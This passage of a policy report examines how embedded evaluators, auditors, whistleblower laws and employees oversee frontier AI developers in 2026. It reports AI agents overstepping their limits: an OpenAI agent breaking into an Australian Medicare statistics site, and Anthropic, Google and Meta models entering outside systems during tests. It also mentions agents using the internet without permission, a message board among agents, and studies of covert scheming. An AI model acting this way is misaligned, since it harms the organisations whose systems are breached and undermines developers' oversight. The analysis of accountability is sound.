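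The company also encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three access levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can still publish without approval. Those at the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

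Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom banking regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Unlike bank examiners, METR also has no authority behind it that can order a company to change what it does.

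**OpenAI's terms.** Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. One gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but if the finding concerned a training run, the run might finish before the public heard about the finding.

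On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
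- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These assessors may find a problem while training is still going on, which a test just before release cannot do, but they have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the four groups has access to Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging system, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' repost of an NPR report). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, so an employee with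 a warning about a run would have good reason to stay silent.

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. That right should at least let readers judge how far to trust Apollo's conclusions.

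In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is significant because an internal model carried out most of the July attack.

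OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Reuters has reported that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. This concern is reasonable when one organisation works inside several competing developers, as METR does. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, though it believes no sensitive information was exposed. TheZvi accepts that full access puts intellectual property at risk, even for a company with nothing else to hide. But Anthropic has trade secrets too, and its published terms are considerably more generous.

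### When the company pays its auditor

An auditor has a reason to avoid reporting bad news if its client chooses it, pays it and can replace it. This conflict of interest will matter more as audits become routine under the Illinois law and the White House Accord.

Some of the best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Changing how auditors are paid might do less for AI, because it is far easier to recheck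 a smoke reading than a judgment about a model's intentions.

A commercial relationship can create a similar conflict even if nobody pays for the assessment. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warned about private evaluators such as Scale AI, which also sold training data to the companies whose models it ranked. They argued that an evaluator can be biased even when it acts in good faith. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

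METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation. It still depends on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues admitted that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of their judgment calls, though they stood by their conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less to fear from a developer it had criticised.

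Accreditation can deal with part of the problem. An accrediting body checks whether an evaluator is competent and independent, and can withdraw its approval. It could forbid evaluators to sell other services to the companies they assess, or require companies to change evaluators every few years. California's AB 1405 proposes a register of AI auditors, which would be a step toward accreditation.

Financial auditing shows why a licence is not enough. Arthur Andersen was a licensed accounting firm when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen more for consulting than for auditing. In 2002, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. But the companies still choose and pay their auditors.

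An accredited evaluator would also have less leverage than a financial auditor. A listed company in the United States must file audited accounts, so an auditor that refuses to approve them can get the company into serious trouble with regulators and investors. No US law requires a developer to get an evaluator's approval before starting or continuing a training run.

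## Why do so many warnings come from employees?

Employees can watch a model change during training, but outsiders usually have to wait for what the company chooses to publish. Staff are therefore the main source of warnings about how a developer weighs risk and what it plans to do next. They have played a much smaller part in exposing accidents. Companies, victims and governments disclosed the main AI break-ins of 2026, and no whistleblower is known to have revealed any of them first. The law protects some employees who report a danger, but usually only if the danger is severe or the company has broken a rule.

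### What employees know during training

Researchers working on a training run can tell whether the model is improving faster than they expected. They also know which failures they have had to fix, and whether a manager has cut a test short or brought a deadline forward. A regulator or customer may get a summary when the company releases the model, and may get nothing if it never does.

In May, for example, outsiders had no way to learn that a team at OpenAI had noticed agents using the internet without permission. Testing schedules are just as hard for outsiders to see. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to finish testing its GPT-4o model in about a week. One source said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

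Staff also notice when a company quietly drops a plan. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power.

Some of this knowledge concerns security. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, testified at a Senate hearing in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models (Hendrix, 2024). A company has little reason to publish a weakness like that, and a test of the finished model would not reveal it.

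### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026?

An incident can also stay hidden from the developer's own staff. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in an internal test. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had recorded it by 12 August. For up to 54 days, then, perhaps no employee knew enough to warn anyone.

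The Australian government's systems had not detected the breach either, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). The website held only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australians. Sam Altman met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, on 1 September and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it by then. On 10 September the company emailed an address that takes security tips from the public. The agency that runs Medicare first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September.

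OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but that doesn't explain why the company wrote to a public mailbox nine days after its chief executive met the deputy prime minister.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. On 18 September Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May.

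Meta has disclosed a case involving its Muse Spark 1.1 model. Mynavi News describes it as a break-in to Meta's own systems, but Jose and Thomas include Meta among the companies whose agents reached external systems.

| Incident | Who detected it | Who made it public | Time from incident to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 97 days |
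| Anthropic: three companies, tests from April | Unclear | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to about four months |
| Google: three companies, May | Unclear | Google, 18 September | About four months |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | Meta | Unclear |

Hugging Face, the victim of July's best-known breach, disclosed it before OpenAI did. Reporters have added details. Reuters, for example, reported that the OpenAI agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company. These cases contradict the claim that insiders are the main source of warnings, if "insiders" means whistleblowers. Employees presumably detected much of what went wrong, but their employers decided when to tell anyone.

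The public cases may be a misleading sample, though, because they include only incidents that a company chose to publish or that someone else found. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI kept from the public more than 50 other incidents in which it lost control of its agents. No employee is known to have leaked them. The number became public because a state official had opened an investigation.

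### Warnings about culture and intentions

Former employees have supplied most of what the public knows about whether a company's leaders take a danger seriously, sometimes at considerable personal loss. Incident reports would not include this information. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Outsiders can therefore infer little about what former staff thought from their silence in those years.

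Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement although he had nearly $2 million in shares at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to reach their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

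Employees still have reason to worry about retaliation, even when nobody can prove it. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the decision was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove retaliation, and argue that the uncertainty discourages other staff from raising concerns.

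The most widely read warning of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had grasped it but believed they must win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly.

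Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sober wording for the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He told *WIRED* that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". An evaluator who reads test results would be unlikely to learn what people in the industry say to each other.

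Jacob Coxon worried that growing pressure would force companies in a race to cut corners or skip steps in their oversight. He did not reveal a hidden accident or a falsified test, and he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, but said current models do not pose that threat. He also wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He said this while still working at Anthropic, which would have been hard to imagine under OpenAI's old terms for departing staff.

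Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed with him. Coxon may have helped bring this about, but the companies were already under pressure over the summer's break-ins.

On 5 October Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared at a New York City Council hearing. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), recently departed staff described a reckless culture at their companies. Turner warned that the United States might be creating its own adversary by building AI that does not share human aims. Like Coxon's posts, the testimony was mostly expert judgment about the future, which the council could not check against documents.

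Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives to the hearing only after the New York City Council threatened them with subpoenas, according to its speaker, Julie Menin, in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that SpaceX stayed away even after it received a subpoena, and that the city is taking legal action. None of the four company representatives who came would estimate the risk of a catastrophe numerically. But OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Because she said this under oath, OpenAI would find it awkward to defend a lower standard later.

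### What protection does an employee have?

Four laws or proposals matter most to someone at a frontier developer. The federal bill is the only one not yet in force.

| Law | What the report must concern | Who is protected | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues |
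| New York labour law | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Managers and public bodies |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a risk of theft of advanced AI | Current and former employees and contractors | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
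| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | People who learned of it through their work | The employer and authorities, or the public in limited cases |

SB 53 matters most in practice, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California. It protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, but few dangers are severe enough to meet its definition. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not count as a protected employee, because his job was to make models more capable. The protection for reporting a breach of the act is probably more useful. An employee who sees a large developer break a promise in its safety framework can report a violation without having to predict a disaster.

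Large developers in California must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must update them every month on what the company is doing. They need to brief directors and senior officers on the reports only once a quarter, so a training run could finish between briefings.

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would set a lower bar by protecting an employee who reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a danger, even one that was not catastrophic. An employee who filed a complaint would have to show that reporting the danger contributed to the dismissal or other retaliation. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This would help the employee when both sides offer a plausible reason for a dismissal. An employee who won could get the job back,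 along with double the lost pay.

Under the bill, the employee would first have to complain to the Labor Department and could go to court only if the department had made no final decision within 180 days. The bill would not protect someone who went straight to the press or posted a warning online. No contract could waive the rights the bill created, so an agreement like OpenAI's old one could not have stopped Kokotajlo from going to Congress, though it might still have kept him from criticising the company in public.

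Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Twenty-two groups supported it in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but a different committee is responsible for the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill then failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against when 60 votes were required, and the Senate made no progress in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

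In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

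The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports about the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office has an encrypted reporting channel that accepts anonymous reports. The directive can also protect someone who goes public if authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But it takes effect through national laws, so an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it against an American employer. The Commission's AI safety unit also has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting cited by Parekh.

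### When a dangerous run breaks no law

Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. The agents would not yet have broken into anything, so there may have been no crime to report. The likely damage was also far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. The EU's research exemption creates a similar difficulty, because a run that falls outside the AI Act can't breach it.

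The federal bill would make the employee's position much stronger. Records of agents reaching the internet without permission would be good evidence of a "substantial and specific" danger. A general fear that the next model will be too powerful would have more difficulty meeting that standard, as would most of what Coxon said in September. The standard suits identifiable faults in a particular system, which is sensible in a law about retaliation because a judge has to decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable.

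But protecting the employee would not stop the run. California's attorney general could sue if OpenAI had broken its framework, and a congressional committee could hold a hearing. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the state laws assume there is a public body with deep technical and legal expertise, and that none exists. Officials might not understand how serious a detailed warning was, and even if they did, they would still need a law that let them act.

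An evaluator inside the company would understand the warning better but would have no more power. The people who could stop the run within minutes all work for OpenAI, so the bill's protection for reports to managers may matter more than its protection for reports to the government. An employee who felt safe enough to keep trying after being refused once might reach someone with the authority to act. The OpenAI leaders who let testing resume in July had not heard about the agents' message board.

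Financial rewards have the same weakness as laws that protect only employees who report illegal conduct, because if the training run broke no law, there would be no fine to share. The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already does this for securities fraud, paying between 10 and 30 per cent. Thirty per cent of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked.

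### How much weight should insiders' warnings carry?

An employee may know one part of a company very well and little about the rest. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, most of it at OpenAI, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. He was well placed to say how fast models were improving and how his colleagues talked, but less so to judge other teams' safety work.

Tighter security will probably make this problem worse. Anthropic's new limits on access to its most sensitive models should make them harder to steal, but also mean that fewer employees can see what the models do. Staff may also miss a serious incident even when they have permission to look, because agents do so much work that nobody can read the billions of records.

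The people who speak out are also unrepresentative of staff as a whole. Employees who are alarmed about AI are more likely to resign over it, and reporters are more likely to call people with alarming stories. Staff who think the risks are manageable mostly stay at work and say nothing. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about catastrophe. Coxon and Hubinger reached similar conclusions, but they worked at the same company and heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached those conclusions independently.

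Money gives most employees a reason to keep quiet. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, which would have taken six months. He gave up money and had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, so his case doesn't fit the common suspicion that people talk about extinction to sell powerful products. Employees could have other motives for speaking out, such as attention or a new career. Kokotajlo now has a professional stake in forecasts of rapid AI progress because he leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes them. But he took his position on OpenAI when it looked likely to cost him a great deal.

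Frank statements from people who stay at a company can help its reputation, even when the statements are sincere. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Anthropic's leaders and employees have always said sensible things about regulation. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he argued that people should now judge the company by its lobbying, which he considers much less sensible.

These biases matter most when an insider gives a probability of disaster, because no one can check the number and outsiders have heard similar ones from chief executives. They matter much less when the insider says that managers shortened a particular test or that a particular safeguard failed, because someone with access to the company's records can check the claim. For the 29 days before OpenAI wrote to Australia, an employee with a copy of the security team's report could have offered evidence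 that could be checked. SB 53 would probably not have protected an employee who told the Australians, because the harm was too small and the law does not list foreign governments as recipients.

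## How much can employees force a company to do?

Employees who are hard to replace can sometimes force a company to reverse a decision within days. OpenAI's staff did this in November 2023, when they brought back the chief executive the board had dismissed. Google's staff pushed the company out of a military contract in 2018, but another company took over the work. No public evidence shows that employees have forced a frontier developer to stop a training run.

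### Sources of bargaining power

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and some of what they learn during a run, such as which fixes failed and why, may not be written down. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* values good researchers at tens of millions of dollars each. It argues that if a dozen of the best threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate. If they left, they could take their knowledge to a rival, and investors might wonder why they had gone.

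Job candidates also have some influence. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He writes that other companies almost always take more interest in a practice once a few candidates have done this. His account makes Anthropic look good, but this could plausibly work for practices that candidates can see from outside. It should work less well for how companies monitor training runs, which candidates can't easily compare.

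Employees can also refuse particular work. One commenter in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, guesses that a company would usually sideline such an employee, because firing them would create a martyr. One person's refusal would barely delay a run, since a colleague could take over, but the run could stop if the whole team operating it refused.

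The National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on unions, gives some protection to employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. An employer can't legally fire them for striking over these issues, although it can hire replacements. Researchers could plausibly treat the automation of their jobs as a working condition, but if they went on strike purely over a danger to the public, the company could fire them. The law also doesn't protect supervisors, who may include some researchers who lead teams.

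An Astral Codex Ten essay argues that top researchers' scarcity protects them better than the law does. But it also reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 after accusing them of leaking information, an accusation the essay describes as probably false. If this account is right, scarcity did not protect those three, though firing dozens of researchers at once would harm the company much more.

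### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles on the use of AI, as Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* recounts.

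The concession cost Google little. The initial contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, which its parent company, Alphabet, took in about every 35 minutes that year. The project continued under Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. In early 2025 Google dropped the section of its principles that ruled out applications likely to cause harm.

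Later protests at Google achieved less. In 2024 the company fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In early 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a joint letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees then asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. Lovely reports that both companies still agreed to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use".

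The signatories of the joint letter accused officials of dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Employees who want their company to pause training face a similar problem, because its executives can point to a rival that would continue.

### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving few details. Three days later, employees threatened in a letter to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who was also a director and had voted to dismiss Altman. On 21 November OpenAI announced that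 Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The staff revolt over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is the strongest example of employee power at a frontier developer, but the employees used that power against the board that was supposed to oversee the company. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last a week. A future board that ordered a halt to training could face the same kind of revolt if most of the staff wanted to continue.

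The dispute was about more than safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Employees had mixed motives. Many trusted Altman or resented the board's silence, but they also stood to lose money, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

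Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to quit believable, because they could have continued much the same work there with plenty of money and chips. Researchers who wanted to stop a dangerous run would have no comparable offer, because a rival would normally hire them to train its own models.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI developers published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It warns that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people can understand or control the results.

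akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the petition's signatory list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. By 4 August the petition had more than 1,300 signatories, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

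Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. In a cautious statement quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

The companies could easily endorse the letter because it contained no demands on them. TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the signatories wanted to prepare for coordination, not to change the pace of development now. It praises this wording for attracting people who disagree about how urgent the danger is. No signatory threatened to strike or resign. The letter is therefore a poor test of what employees can force their employers to do, though it is good evidence of what many of them believe.

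Over the next two months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began work on a standards body, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite AI companies to talks on pacing the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. President Trump, whose government the letter addressed, dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in mid-September. Later that month his administration agreed to regular talks with China and signed the voluntary White House Accord, but neither created a mechanism for slowing development.

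It is hard to say how much of this came from the letter, because the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic also drew attention to the subject. Endorsing the letter did not commit a company to tough legislation. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised the company's draft bill for making a dangerous model harder to block. Anthropic then promised to revise part of the bill.

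### What weakens employees

Employees who own shares have a financial reason to avoid hurting the company. Anthropic's stock-market listing made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. A long strike could reduce the value of their shares. But employees who have already sold some shares can afford to resign. The listing probably discourages action against the company most among those still waiting to receive or sell most of their shares.

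A threat by one company's staff is weaker when rival developers can carry on with the work. Executives fear that agreeing among themselves to slow down would break competition law, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). An Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that employee groups at two companies could each promise to refuse the same work, such as building a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, so that their executives would have less reason to fear losing the race to each other. The essay acknowledges that such a deal may be borderline legal and that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build the model.

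Most tech workers are much easier to replace than star researchers. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the industry had laid off close to 400,000 people since 2025. More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's use of their computer activity to train AI, but Meta can replace many of them more easily than the people who manage its largest training runs.

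AI may eventually make the researchers replaceable too. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that figure, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The company had earlier reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May. That figure measures the volume of code, so it is weak evidence of who decides what to build or who notices when an experiment has gone wrong.

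In the short term, automation could make some employees more powerful. If one researcher supervises work that used to occupy ten, that person's resignation disrupts more work. But the company also needs fewer people to continue. In 2023 OpenAI could hardly have operated with only the few dozen employees who hadn't signed the letter, but a developer with capable research agents might manage with a loyal group of that size. Astral Codex Ten expects AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and urges them to organise before then.

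### Should they leave or stay?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI methods, advised researchers who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He also warns from his own experience that people can talk themselves into continuing work they love.

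*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that most safety work at these companies helps excuse the training of larger models. This is a serious objection to staying, but it seems too broad, since some safety work can lead to a halt, such as monitoring that alerts staff when a model escapes.

Bengio concedes that employees have access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build safer AI. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in the outcome, but he can also offer some researchers jobs where they would not be helping a frontier company.

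The usual argument for staying is that the company would replace anyone who quit. A commenter in *Do you work at an AI lab please quit* puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50 per cent, yet thinks a worried researcher should probably stay. The commenter argues that the company would hire someone almost as skilled who cared less, and that the researcher would be gone if staff later jointly demanded a pause. This argument is strongest for an engineer whose job many others could do, and weaker for a group that resigns together, because the company can't replace them all quickly.

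In *Safety researchers should take public stance*, an Anthropic researcher who works on making models more capable says they would probably quit if large numbers of people at rival companies felt the same way, but doesn't believe that they do. If many employees think like this, they may all stay, each waiting for the others to quit. A pledge that took effect only once enough people at every company had signed could help, since nobody would have to resign alone.

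Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) worries that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and doubts that governments will restrain development while outsiders can't see it. His move gives METR someone who knows how a developer works, but leaves Anthropic with one fewer safety researcher.

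Employees can more easily justify staying if they have decided in advance what they would refuse to do. Someone who stays to support a future pause, but never decides what would make them act, gives the company the same labour as a colleague with no concerns.

### Employees and outside overseers

| Who | How early do they know? | Can they compel a halt? | Do they answer to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
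| Employees | During the run, if they have access | Only by refusing work or leaving in large numbers | No |
| Embedded evaluators | During the run, within the agreed access | No | No, but they can publish findings |
| US Commerce Department | When a developer or someone else tells it | It can restrict foreigners' access; no clear power over training | Yes, through the president and Congress |
| European Commission | When a developer notifies it or it asks | It can keep a model off the EU market; power over training is uncertain | Yes, through the European Parliament |
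| US courts | After someone sues | Yes, if the plaintiff proves a case | Partly, through public reasons and appeals |

Employees' greatest advantage is timing. The current and former staff who asked for a "right to warn" in 2024 wrote that, without effective government oversight, they were "among the few people" who could hold the companies accountable to the public, The Hill reported. That is a good argument for letting them speak, but it doesn't give them a mandate to decide for everyone which risks are acceptable. They own shares in the company, and nobody outside it can remove them. Employees acting together might stop a reckless run, but they could also keep a cautious board from stopping one.

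### Has staff pressure caused a pause?

The clearest evidence that employees forced a halt would be a dated demand from staff for that halt, a refusal by executives, and then a decision to stop with no new incident or government request to explain it. Internal messages could establish the order of events, and reporters sometimes obtain them. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), for example, drew on a set of OpenAI's Slack messages. Nothing similar has come to light for any of the pauses in training.

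Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach is enough to explain that decision, although executives may prefer to credit an incident rather than their own staff.

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is a better candidate for a decision forced by employees, because no incident prompted it and some AI workers had been urging executives to pause since September. But Amodei had himself publicly called for slower development, so the delay doesn't show that employees made him do something he opposed.

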